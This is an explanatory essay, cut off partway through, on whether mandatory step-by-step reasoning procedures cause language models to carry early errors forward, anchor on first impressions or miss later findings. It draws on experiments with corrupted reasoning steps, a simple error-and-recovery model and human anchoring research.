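# Do mandatory step-by-step reasoning procedures make AI models anchor on early errors and miss later findings?

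## What a mandated reasoning procedure is and what it is accused of

A mandated reasoning procedure is a fixed sequence of steps that a developer requires an AI model to complete, in order, before it gives its answer. For example, a code-review tool might have to summarise a file before it looks for faults, or a medical tool might have to list a patient's symptoms before it proposes a diagnosis. Developers use these procedures to make the model's work careful and easy for others to check. Critics suspect that the procedures themselves can make answers worse. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, produce text a fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on all the text before it, so a mistake in an early step may carry through to the conclusion. Following the steps may also keep a model from finding something it would have found without them.

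### Reasoning in writing

A language model can answer a question directly, or it can first write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, trace this method to 2022, when Wei and colleagues prompted models to write such steps and Kojima and colleagues got a similar effect from an instruction as short as "think step by step". A chain of thought often helps with arithmetic and logic because the model builds each line on the earlier ones, including any that are wrong.

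A reasoning model is trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to produce a long chain of thought before answering. Reinforcement learning makes outputs that score well more likely. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* describes such models as generating "an internal chain of thought", and its *Reasoning best practices* advises developers to drop "think step by step" because it is unnecessary and sometimes a hindrance. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) note in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that the flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept a request with reasoning switched off. Without instructions on how to reason, a current flagship model therefore does free-form reasoning, in which it chooses its own steps and their order.

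### Four ways to impose a procedure

A scaffold is a structure imposed from outside on how a model reasons, such as a list of steps or a template. A mandated scaffold has steps that the model must complete in a given order, whatever the case. Developers can impose one in roughly four ways, some of which constrain the model more strictly than others.

The simplest way to mandate a procedure is to write the steps into the prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* contains an example that begins "First inspect A, then inspect B, then compare every field". The model keeps to such an order only as far as it follows instructions. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra follows instructions more closely than earlier models and can be more sensitive to those in "skills" (files of instructions for particular tasks) and in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents. If that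 is right, a procedure that a team wrote long ago and forgot may now affect the model's work more than it used to.

A developer can also require an output with labelled fields, such as "summary", then "diagnosis", then "evidence". The model fills in the fields from top to bottom, so their order determines when it commits to each answer. Software can enforce the template by blocking any fragment that would break it.

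In a pipeline, the developer splits the work into separate calls to the model. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls this prompt chaining. Each call processes the output of the one before, and ordinary code can check the results between calls. If later calls receive only a summary and not the original case, they can't use any details the summary left out.

Training can impose a procedure too. If a developer scores a model's outputs partly on whether certain steps appear in a certain order, the model will learn to follow that order unprompted. This kind of mandate is the hardest to study because researchers can't remove it by deleting an instruction. A fair test would need a second model trained the same way but without that part of the score.

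Discussions of mandated reasoning tend to conflate asking a model to reason, telling it what to cover, and telling it what order to work in. "Think it through before you answer" only asks for reasoning. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested that request in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* and found modest average gains for models without built-in reasoning and marginal ones for reasoning models, which took 20 to 80% longer to answer. A coverage list names things the model must check, in any order. A mandated scaffold is the only one of the three that fixes the order of the steps.

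These are easy to confuse because real procedures usually contain all of them at once. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, for instance, recommends numbered steps "when the order or completeness of steps matters", but completeness needs only a coverage list. The vocabulary can also be confusing. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) uses "scaffolding" for a plain request to think step by step, which imposes no particular steps.

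### A file with two bugs

Suppose a model is reviewing a code file from an online shop. The file exports each month's invoices to the accounts department and has two unrelated bugs. Near the top, a date comparison uses "before" instead of "on or before", so the export drops every invoice from the last day of the month. About two hundred lines later, the code opens a database connection and never closes it if an error occurs. After enough errors, the server runs out of connections. The developer has given the model four steps: summarise, name the most likely fault, gather evidence, and recommend a fix.

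The job is realistic, and current models do it well but still miss some bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports that the top five findings from Claude Opus 5 covered 79.6% of the bugs people had caught before a change was merged into the shared code, and 64.2% of those people caught only afterwards.

The summary can introduce an error. Suppose the model writes that the file "exports all invoices dated before the last day of the month". This accurately describes the code, but it presents the bug as part of the specification, so any later step that relies on it will treat the missing day as intended. This is error propagation, in which a wrong intermediate step leads to a wrong final answer because later steps build on it. The model can still recover by rereading the code and noticing the slip, or by ignoring the summary. It can't reread the code in a pipeline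 whose second call sees only the summary.

The model must name a suspect in the second step, before it gathers any evidence in the third. Suppose it names the rounding of sales tax, which actually works correctly. It may then find a line showing that the rounding works but keep its suspicion. This would be anchoring, which means giving early information more weight than it deserves when later evidence arrives. Or it may quote one line that seems to fit and go straight to the fix, without opening the tests that would have shown whether the suspicion was right. This would be premature closure, which means accepting a conclusion before gathering or weighing the evidence it needs. The final report could be identical in both cases, even though the model saw the contrary evidence only in the first.

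Now suppose the model makes no mistake at any step. It names the date bug, finds the right evidence and recommends the right fix, but doesn't report the open connection. Research on radiologists uses the term "satisfaction of search" for cases where people miss a further finding because they have already found another. The model may have stopped looking for the same reason. But the procedure only has room for one fault, "the most likely fault", so the model may instead have noticed the open connection and had no step in which to report it. A longer search would help if the model stopped looking, but if it had nowhere to report the connection, the developer only needs to change "fault" to "faults".

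A reasoning model may find both bugs in its free-form reasoning and only then fill in the four steps. In that case, the mandate would affect how the model reports the bugs but have little effect on how it searches for them.

### Why developers prescribe steps, and why some now advise against it

The main arguments for prescribing steps are thoroughness, consistency and ease of checking. A model that must gather evidence cannot openly skip to the fix, and a hundred reviews that follow the same sequence are easier to compare than a hundred that use different sequences. Anthropic recommends fixed workflows for well-defined tasks because they are predictable and consistent, and it also considers separate calls useful when a developer wants to inspect the intermediate outputs. Stepwise text gives an overseer much more to check than the recommended fix alone. Anand and colleagues observe that it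 gives readers places to look for local mistakes, although they doubt that it always reflects how the model reached its answer.

Model developers are among those who make the accusation. OpenAI warns that prompts written for earlier models, which strayed more easily, tend to specify too much of the procedure, and that with GPT-5.5 this can "narrow the model's search space". It advises against telling the model to inspect A and then B unless every step is required. Anthropic tells users of its current models to prefer general instructions to prescriptive steps because "Claude's reasoning frequently exceeds what a human would prescribe". Both companies see their models used widely, so their advice deserves some weight, but OpenAI gives no measurement to support its warning about search. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that leaner prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15% in a sample of internal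 coding tests. Those prompts had fewer repeated instructions and examples and simpler tool descriptions, so the gain is weak evidence about the effect of prescribing the order of steps.

Diagnostic medicine is a good source of exact concepts for this question. A doctor receives information in sequence, from the patient's history to the examination to the test results, and has to form a view before all of it is in. A radiologist searches an image without knowing how many abnormalities it holds, much as a reviewer searches a file without knowing how many bugs it holds. Later tests often reveal what was there, so researchers can count and classify the errors. Hospitals have also tried mandated procedures, giving their staff checklists and prescribed viewing orders. When applied to a language model, however, "anchoring" describes a pattern in its outputs, which may not have the same cause as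 anchoring in a person.

### The two claims and the comparison they need

The accusation is that a mandated procedure carries early errors into the conclusion (the propagation claim) and stops the model from finding things it would otherwise have found later (the missed-finding claim). Either claim could be true without the other. In the shop example, a model might correct its bad summary every time and still report only one bug.

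Both claims are about what the mandate changes, so testing either one means running the same model on the same cases with and without the mandate. Missed findings are measured by recall, the share of the findings present that the model reports. Suppose a hundred files contain two bugs each, and the model reports 120 of the 200 under the mandate, a recall of 60%. If it also reports 120 when it reasons freely, the mandate has not lowered recall, even though the model missed 80 bugs. If it reports 150 when it reasons freely, the mandate has lowered recall by 15 percentage points.

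Propagation takes a little more arithmetic. The chance that an early error spoils the answer is the chance of making one, multiplied by the chance that it survives to the end:

P(answer spoiled) = P(early error) × P(error survives, given that it occurred)

The propagation claim concerns the second factor, how often early errors survive, but a mandate can also change the first, how often they occur. For example, if a compulsory summary halved early misreadings from 20% of files to 10%, while the rigid order raised their survival rate from 50% to 80%, they would spoil 8% of answers with the mandate and 10% without it. The developer would then be right to keep the procedure even though the propagation claim was true.

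A failure under a scaffold is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the scaffold caused it. In *Beyond Single Bugs*, Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had a language model plant one, three, five or nine security flaws in files of code. They then gave five models the definitions of 25 common flaw types and told them to identify every flaw present. This gave the models a coverage list but no order of steps. On C files, Llama-3.3-70B's recall was 94% with one flaw, 62% with three and 46% with nine. If the models had followed a four-step procedure with the same result, most readers would have blamed the steps. However, the models are now old, recall would also fall if the planting model had left out some of the nine flaws, and on Python files Llama did better with nine flaws (59%) than with one (51%). Still, the study shows that models can miss many flaws when nobody prescribes a sequence.

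Chance differences between runs are large as well. *PROBE* (2026), a study of bug-finding agents, reports that when GPT-5.6 Luna repeated the same search, on average only 57% of one run's findings turned up in another. The figure for Muse Spark 1.3 was 63%, and total recall hardly changed. If someone ran the shop file once with the four steps and once without, one run could easily miss a bug that the other found, purely by chance.

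Comparing a model with and without a mandated procedure also requires deciding what "without" means. Ariel and colleagues measured how much a chain of thought improved a commercial model's score on competition mathematics with its reasoning mode off. The gain was only 2.7 points when the baseline merely asked the model to skip its working, because the model often wrote it anyway. The gain was 16.0 points when they began the baseline answer for the model and cut it off after a few words. Most of the measured benefit therefore depended on the choice of baseline. For the two claims here, the proper baseline is free-form reasoning, since a comparison with a bare answer would mix the benefit of reasoning with any harm from a fixed order.

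The two arms should differ only in the mandate. Anyone who imposes steps through labelled fields also imposes a format, which can itself reduce accuracy. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) defines this loss as performance in free text minus performance in the required format. All six open-weight models it tested (models whose parameters anyone can download) lost accuracy on average, mostly because of the request in the prompt and only slightly because of the software that enforces the format. Three newer closed models showed almost no loss from the request alone. Letting a model reason freely first and fill in the format afterwards recovered most of what the open models had lost. In the shop example, a developer who wants the four steps as fields should ask for the free-form review in the same file format, or any loss caused by the format will look like an effect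 of the order of the steps.

*Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance* (Chai and Zomorrodi, 2025) compared plain prompts with a structured method on 36 published clinical cases. With the structured method, ChatGPT-4o's score for choosing diagnostic tests rose from 30.8% to 50.7%, while its score for listing possible diagnoses fell from 71.1% to 56.0%. These results don't establish that a prescribed procedure narrowed the model's search. The method combined step-by-step reasoning with worked examples and a vote over reshuffled answer options, and few of the differences were statistically significant. Chai and Zomorrodi say they could not determine the mechanism from their data. A more informative approach is the one OpenAI suggests for trimming prompts, which is to remove one group of instructions at a time and rerun the same tests.

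The answer may also depend on the model. Khan compared a plain request for step-by-step reasoning with a prompt whose rules forbade outside knowledge and common sense, using school mathematics problems. GPT-4o solved 97 of 100 problems with the rules and 93 without, but GPT-5 fell from 96.4% to 94.0% over 1,317 problems with them, partly because it took the wording too literally. Khan ran each problem only once, and four problems in 100 is a small difference. The rules also required no particular order, except that the answer come last. Even so, the reversal is a reason to repeat any such comparison when the model changes, rather than assuming a result from a 2024 model still holds for current ones.

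## How an early error spreads or is repaired along a sequence of steps

A common argument against long procedures rests on one line of arithmetic. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step is enough to spoil the answer. The chance of a correct answer after n steps is then

accuracy = p^n

If each step has a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all steps are correct is 0.95^10, or about 60%, for ten steps and about 21% for thirty. On this view, every additional mandatory step lowers accuracy, and any early error makes the final answer wrong.

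Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) state in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that the formula assumes accuracy is the same at every step and the model never corrects itself. They treat it as a rough guide and conclude, encouragingly, that small gains in accuracy make much longer tasks possible. At 95% accuracy per step, the chance of a run without errors drops below one half at 14 steps. At 99% it does so at 69 steps, and at 99.9% at 693.

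For mandated steps, the formula's most important assumption is that the model has zero probability of correcting an earlier error. In the shop example, a model that misdescribed the date bug in its summary could still reread the code and discard the summary.

### Adding repair to the formula

Let e be the chance that a step turns correct working into wrong working, and let r be the recovery rate, the chance that a step turns wrong working back into correct working. If P(n) is the chance that the working is correct after n steps, then

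P(n+1) = P(n)(1 − e) + (1 − P(n))r

The first term covers working that was correct and stayed correct, and the second covers working that was wrong and was then corrected. When r = 0, the second term is zero and the formula reduces to the old one, with p = 1 − e.

Take e = 0.05 and start from correct working. After one step, P is 0.95. If r is 0.3, the second step gives 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.9175, against 0.9025 without repair. The difference is small at first and grows with the number of steps:

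| Recovery rate r | Correct after 10 steps | Correct after 30 steps | Long-run level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 21% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 86% | 86% | 86% |

In the long run, the probability that the working is correct settles at r/(e + r), where e is the chance at each step that correct working goes wrong and r is the chance that wrong working is repaired. At that level, new errors and repairs balance. A model that repairs wrong working only one time in ten at each step still levels off at two thirds correct if e is one in twenty.

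A mandatory procedure makes early errors more harmful mainly if it lowers the repair rate, r. Free-form reasoning lets a model return to any earlier point when something looks wrong. A mandate can prevent this by forbidding the model to reopen a finished step, or by giving later calls a summary instead of the original file. If this cut r from 0.3 to 0.1 and left the error rate, e, unchanged, accuracy after ten steps would fall from 86% to 73%. If the mandate changed neither rate, it would not cause this kind of harm, even if early errors often reached the conclusion.

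Fewer errors can offset poorer recovery, as with the compulsory summary in the earlier example. Halving e to 0.025 while cutting r to 0.1 would give 85% after ten steps, almost the same as without the mandate. A procedure that requires checking against the source might even raise r.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same equation for a related process, in which a model answers a question and then re-answers it several times, each time seeing its latest answer. The equation's two rates come from *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024), which separates a model's ability to keep a right answer from its ability to fix a wrong one. Yang and colleagues estimated both rates from a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy of eight models, including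 GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B. When the researchers started the models from artificially better or worse first answers, accuracy settled at the same level, as the equation implies.

That is encouraging evidence about early errors, but it comes from rounds of self-correction, where the model answers the whole question again each time. In a step-by-step procedure, each step has a different task. If step two requires the model to name the most likely fault, it gets only one attempt, and whether step three can correct a bad choice depends on what the procedure allows.

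### What models do after a corrupted step

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured how often a wrong step survives by inserting errors into a model's reasoning. They took questions the model had answered correctly in at least three written steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. In an arithmetic problem, they might change a 2 to a 7 or a plus to a minus. In a multiple-choice question, they might confidently assert a wrong option or rule out the right one.

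The main model was Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model, and the results covered 21,238 continuations. A wrong answer followed in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K (school word problems), 22.3% on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). Wrong answers were more common on benchmarks where the model's unaided accuracy was lower, at 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9% respectively.

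Jia and Mu had altered numbers only in GSM8K, not in the other two sets, so the type of error might have explained the gap. They then tested the missing combinations. False claims in words spoiled only 6.5% of GSM8K answers, while altered numbers spoiled 64.5% of answers to the multistep arithmetic problems in BBH. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explained. A model relies on its written steps when a problem is near the limit of its ability, but hardly needs them when the problem is easy, so a bad step then does little damage.

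The BBH figure is probably too high. When two people relabelled a random sample of continuations, they attributed 24% of the BBH cases to the inserted error, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. The scoring had misread some correct answers as failures. The ranking of the three sets stayed the same, with 15% for MMLU and none for GSM8K.

Most recoveries on GSM8K were silent. In 94.5% of continuations, the model used the right numbers as if the altered step weren't there, and it pointed out the mistake in only 1.6%. The exact percentages depend on how the researchers worded the instructions to the model that labelled the cases. Silent recovery also raises the question of whether written steps reflect a model's real reasoning. A model following a procedure can ignore a bad step only if it still has the original question to work from.

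Models differed widely in how often they followed the inserted error to a wrong answer. Llama-3.1-8B did so in 12.4% of GSM8K cases, 62.8% of MMLU cases and 65.5% of BBH cases. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8%, even though its unaided accuracy was lower than Gemma's on all three sets. This suggests that reasoning training helps models recover more often. However, Jia and Mu altered the steps this model wrote after its private reasoning had ended, so it may already have worked out the answer. They also kept only its longer solutions, which makes the percentages hard to compare exactly.

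von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, intervened in the private reasoning itself. They interrupted nine open-weight reasoning models at five points in chains of thought that had led to correct answers. Some interruptions were hostile, such as a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact, while others were merely irrelevant, such as a paragraph from Wikipedia. Each model then continued eight times from the damaged text, and the researchers counted it as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

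Robustness was close to perfect in most cases. The two strongest models stayed above 99% after five successive wrong steps, with some of their own reasoning between the steps. Recovery depended mainly on which model continued the reasoning. When the 32-billion-parameter QwQ took over a damaged chain from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it was robust on 97.1% of problems. When the smaller model took over from QwQ, it was robust on 67.1%. A wrong step also lengthened the remaining reasoning by roughly 9 to 32% in eight of the nine models, and made it nearly five times as long in the other.

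The most consistent damage came from an intervention meant to be harmless, in which another model paraphrased the reasoning so far. Paraphrasing reduced the share of sentences expressing doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", from the usual 15% or so to 7%, and the share stayed near 8% in what the original model wrote next. Final accuracy dropped, though it generally remained high. When the paraphrasing came early, most of the models also shortened their reasoning by around 60%.

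This is the closest evidence that the form of a procedure can lower r. A template that asks for confident, finished statements might suppress doubt in the same way. But the experiment doesn't isolate recovery, because the rewritten chains contained no planted error and accuracy may have fallen because the models reasoned for less time. Adding "Wait" after an intervention gave mixed support for the idea that doubt leads to repair. On logic problems, it raised robustness by up to 20.5 percentage points after a switch to an unrelated topic, but by less than one point after a wrong step.

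*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examines failures that arose without tampering, and helps separate the error rate, e, from the recovery rate, r. On two visual reasoning benchmarks, reasoning models did better mainly because they made fewer errors. Logical failures appeared in 32 to 45% of their attempts, compared with 53 to 55% for ordinary instruction-following models, and both kinds of model recovered at similar rates. On tasks that reward step-by-step computation, reasoning models recovered two to three times as often as ordinary models. On LogiQA2, a logic benchmark, the ordinary models recovered more often and scored higher overall. Reasoning training may therefore lower e on one task and raise r on another, and on some tasks it may do neither.

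### Errors that make further errors likelier

The recovery formula treats e as constant, which is also a simplification. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with a task in which each step was trivial. They gave a model a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. At each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning, because the instructions fixed what to do and when. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but by turn 15 even the best in the initial comparison, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half its runs.

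To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial histories containing a chosen share of mistakes. They scored each turn by whether the model updated its previous total correctly, so a wrong total carried forward did not count as a new error. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower when the history contained more mistakes, an effect they call self-conditioning. This is plausibly because language models learn to continue text in keeping with what came before, so a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely. In larger models, the length of the conversation reduced accuracy much less, but mistakes in the history still reduced it.

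The same paper reports a different result for Qwen3 models in thinking mode, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. It offers two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may make a model focus more on solving the task than on continuing the text, or the model may see less of its past because the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns. The models' reasoning did not refer back to previous answers, and removing the history also helped models that weren't in thinking mode. Asking these models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

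These results come from one family of models on one kind of task, so they don't show that every current reasoning model is immune. If thinking mode protects a model by letting it disregard its earlier answers, a procedure that requires each step to build on the last may remove some of that protection.

Errors also cluster when researchers don't insert any. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, studied puzzles in which a model rearranges a list by swapping neighbouring items and writes down the list after each swap. The error rate was 0.031 after a correct step and 0.089 after a wrong one, nearly three times as high. Some of this difference may arise without one error causing another. Errors are more common in harder puzzles and later in a chain, so the step after an error is more likely to be a difficult one. The figures measure new errors, not how often the model repaired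 old ones, though a second error does make the list harder to correct.

Whole wrong answers in a model's context have a similar effect. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that accuracy drops by 10 to 42% with one earlier mistake in the context and by 24 to 62% with five. Accuracy could fall even on questions that a model reliably solved with no earlier answers in its context. The models also became more confident in an answer after seeing it, even when it was wrong.

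Going back over a failed attempt may therefore be a poor way to repair it. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compared ways for small code-writing models to recover from a program that didn't work. Models that saw their failed program tended to write nearly the same one again. Asking them to explain what had gone wrong reduced the repetition, but at 1.5 billion parameters this method still solved 6.1 percentage points fewer problems than starting again without the failed program. At 7 billion parameters the two methods tied, although the explanations made the output 2.5 times as long. A procedure that tells a model to "review your previous step" may therefore repair fewer errors than one that sends it back to the original material.

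Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, shows that the recovery rate can depend heavily on what is in the model's context. Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, processed a ledger of 400 records and wrote a running count on every line. Without intervention, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then replaced one count in the model's own history with a number that was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. In another 20 runs, software inserted the true count before each later message, and the model returned to the right number within two steps every time.

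In the formula, r went from 0 to nearly 1 with no change to the model. The reminder came from software that already had the correct count. A developer can provide such software for a counter but not for a diagnosis or a code review, where the nearest equivalent is to show the model the original case at every step.

However, adding text before each step can also cause errors. When Serval repeated the task's rules before every record, the model made an error in recognising duplicate records within 25 steps in all eight runs. Blocks of irrelevant text before each record made the counter fail in every run. Procedures often repeat their instructions at each stage, and in a small model this can raise e, regardless of its effect on r.

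### Whether early or late errors do more damage

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether earlier or later errors do more harm. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, corrupted single steps in solutions to GSM8K problems and had Qwen2.5-7B resume from there. In four-step solutions, a wrong number lowered accuracy by 14.64 percentage points at step 2, 29.56 at step 3 and 51.69 at step 4. They concluded that near the end of a solution, a model becomes committed to its line of reasoning and loses the ability to correct itself. Jia and Mu found the opposite trend. An altered step led to a wrong answer in 33.5% of cases when it came a quarter of the way through, 27.4% halfway and 22.5% at three quarters.

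The content of the last step explains much of the conflict. In a school word problem, the last step usually computes the answer. In Zhang and colleagues' example of a late error, a baker has 90 cookies and bakes 30 more, and the corrupted final step gives the sum as 115. The error has no later steps to spread through because it is already the answer. Their results for swapped operators, such as a minus in place of a plus, support this reading. A swap at step 2 lowered scores by 43.97 points in two-step solutions but by only 17.91 points in three-step solutions, where one more step followed.

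The recovery formula predicts this pattern. If e and r stay constant, the damage from one wrong step shrinks by a factor of 1 − e − r with each later step, because each gives another chance to repair the error. With e = 0.05 and r = 0.3, a wrong step lowers the chance of a correct ending by 65 percentage points if one step follows it, 12 points if five follow and 2 points if nine follow. The drops of 51.69, 29.56 and 14.64 points in four-step solutions fit the formula well, since they roughly halve with each extra step left for repair.

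The paper's appendix gives a second set of drops for wrong numbers at steps 2, 3 and 4: 59.92, 60.47 and 61.70 points. These are almost equal, and they don't agree with the first set. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the claim that late errors are worse has weak support except at the final step.

Jia and Mu's results do not fit a constant recovery rate. In their data, the share of wrong answers rose from 19.7% when one or two steps remained to 41.0% when nine or more did. This may be partly because harder problems take more steps, and difficulty was by far the strongest influence in their study. Another possible reason is that later steps can reinforce an error as well as repair it. For example, if the shop summary presents the missing day as intended, the model may collect lines of code that agree with the summary in the evidence step. It would then have to revise both the summary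 and the evidence to correct the error.

The two papers also tested different kinds of problems. Zhang and colleagues used only school arithmetic, where a model can often recompute a number from the question. Such problems contributed little to Jia and Mu's trend, because Gemma-2-9B recovered from almost every error on them. In Jia and Mu's tests, most of the harm from early errors occurred on harder questions, where the model depended on what it had already written. Extra steps seem to help when the model can redo the work independently and to hurt when each step builds on the one before.

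Early interventions also hurt reasoning models most in the experiments by von Recum and colleagues, though the effect was small because the models usually recovered. *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (2026) reports the opposite pattern, with errors inserted late in a chain of medical reasoning hurting more than early ones. But it measured the judged quality of the whole chain, and it suggests that human and model graders may give more weight to what they read last. A low grade for a chain with a bad ending is therefore weak evidence of whether the model could have recovered.

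Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, studied where naturally occurring failures begin. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model attempt competition mathematics problems, split its reasoning into segments and used Gemini 3 Pro, with human checks, to mark the segments that introduced an error fatal to the answer. More than 85% of failures began in the first 30% of the text, and 43.5% of the failed attempts contained exactly one invalid segment. After the error, the model typically continued at length with steps that followed sensibly from the false premise, so the error spread even though most of the later steps contained no new mistake.

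The 85% figure overstates how early the failures came, because failed attempts were much longer than successful ones and most of the extra length came after the error. Suppose a correct solution would have taken 40 segments and the model goes wrong at segment 20, halfway through. If it continues to segment 100, the error counts as falling in the first 20% of the text. The method also leaves out mistakes that the model repaired, so it can't show whether the model is less likely to repair early errors than late ones.

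Zhu and colleagues also had the model continue several times from the last valid segment before each failure. In more than 20% of the failed attempts, at least one new continuation reached the right answer. A procedure that let the model return to that point could have corrected some of these attempts, if that point could be identified. In the remaining cases, the model failed again even without the wrong step, so forbidding it to go back would have done little harm.

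In a procedure's design, the position of a step matters less than what information the model has in later steps and what earlier work it can redo. A faulty summary at the start does limited harm if the model returns to the file afterwards. If the final step is faulty, no later step can correct it, so any check has to come from outside the sequence.

### From inserted errors to mandated steps

Planted errors differ from the errors that models make themselves. Jia and Mu acknowledge that no model would spontaneously write some of the sentences they planted. A planted mistake often contradicts what the model would have worked out, so it is easy to notice or ignore. A model's own mistake may come from a misunderstanding that persists when the model checks its work. Jia and Mu also kept only problems that the models had first solved correctly, as did von Recum and colleagues. Models make more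 early errors on problems they find hard, and they probably recover from those errors less often than the near-perfect rates for planted errors suggest.

The age and size of the models, by contrast, may make these experiments overstate how often early errors persist in current models. The experiments require researchers to edit a model's text partway through, which is easier with small open-weight models. Jia and Mu tested nothing larger than 9 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues ran their insertions on a 7-billion-parameter model, and the largest reasoning model in von Recum and colleagues' study had 32 billion. Current flagship models are far more capable, and since both capability and reasoning training usually went with better recovery, they probably repair more of their early errors on problems of the same difficulty. But developers also give them harder problems, and on those they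 may depend on their written steps as heavily as Gemma-2-9B did on BBH.

More fundamentally, none of these studies compared a mandated order of steps with a free one. Sinha and colleagues and Serval fixed what the model had to do at each turn, but neither included a condition in which the model chose its own steps. Studies of pipelines in which experts correct one stage and rerun the rest come closer to testing a procedure.

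Experiments that insert an early error guarantee that one occurs, then measure how often it survives. The results show that models condition on bad steps, particularly on hard problems and when the models can't return to the source. They don't show that a mandated order of steps produces more bad steps than free-form reasoning does, or makes them harder to repair.

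## Anchoring: giving too much weight to what came first

Anchoring can spoil a conclusion even when every step is correct, unlike error propagation, which starts from a false statement. In the shop example, the model might suspect the sales tax rounding because a developer rewrote it last week, and keep suspecting it after a test shows that the rounding works. A reviewer who checks each step will find no false statement, because the mistake is that the model gave the test result too little weight.

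*Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* defines anchoring, in terms of probability, as setting the final estimate too close to a starting value. This can happen because the starting value was irrelevant, or because the reasoner undervalues new information that contradicts a first impression. The second cause is more likely in a reasoning procedure, since its early steps are usually relevant to the case.

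### A test based on order

Bayes' rule sets a standard for how much a finding should count:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Two findings are conditionally independent if neither changes the probability of the other, both among patients who have the disease and among those who don't. Each finding then has the same ratio wherever it comes in the sequence. Multiplying the ratios gives the same product in any order, so the order doesn't affect the final probability.

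Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of a disease, which is odds of 1 to 4. One finding has a likelihood ratio of 6 and another has a ratio of 1/6, so they cancel out and the correct final probability is 20%. Suppose also that a doctor underweights whichever finding comes second by using the square root of its ratio, which is about 2.45 instead of 6, or 0.41 instead of 0.17.

| Order of findings | After the first | After both, weighed correctly | After both, second one underweighted |
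|---|---|---|---|
| 6, then 1/6 | 60% | 20% | 38% |
| 1/6, then 6 | 4% | 20% | 9% |

The doctor has the same facts in both rows but reaches a probability about four times as high in one as in the other. An ordinary error, such as misreading the ratio of 6 as 12, would lead to the same answer of 33% in either order if the doctor weighed everything correctly from there.

The test has limits. Order effects can also favour the latest evidence. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites work by Hogarth and Einhorn which found that people can give too much weight to either the first or the latest evidence, depending on the sequence. Order can also carry information. If patients tend to mention their worst symptom first, it is reasonable to give that symptom extra weight. Finally, a reasoner who overrates one finding wherever it appears will pass the test, because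 the answer is equally wrong in every order.

### Anchoring in people

Tversky and Kahneman (1974) gave the classic demonstration of anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of volunteers and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed. They then asked the volunteers to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw a 10 and 45 among people who saw a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

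Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments is closer to a reasoning procedure. They gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the results to students multiplying the first few numbers and then adjusting upwards too little. If so, the anchors were correct partial results that the students had calculated themselves.

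Evidence from medical practice is harder to get. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a review of research on emergency care outside hospitals, found only three studies that reported on anchoring, two of them qualitative. The strongest field study, *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023), analysed 108,019 emergency visits to US veterans' hospitals by patients with heart failure who had come in short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung that doctors need to find quickly. In 4.1% of the visits, a triage nurse mentioned heart failure when recording the reason for the visit, before the physician saw the patient.

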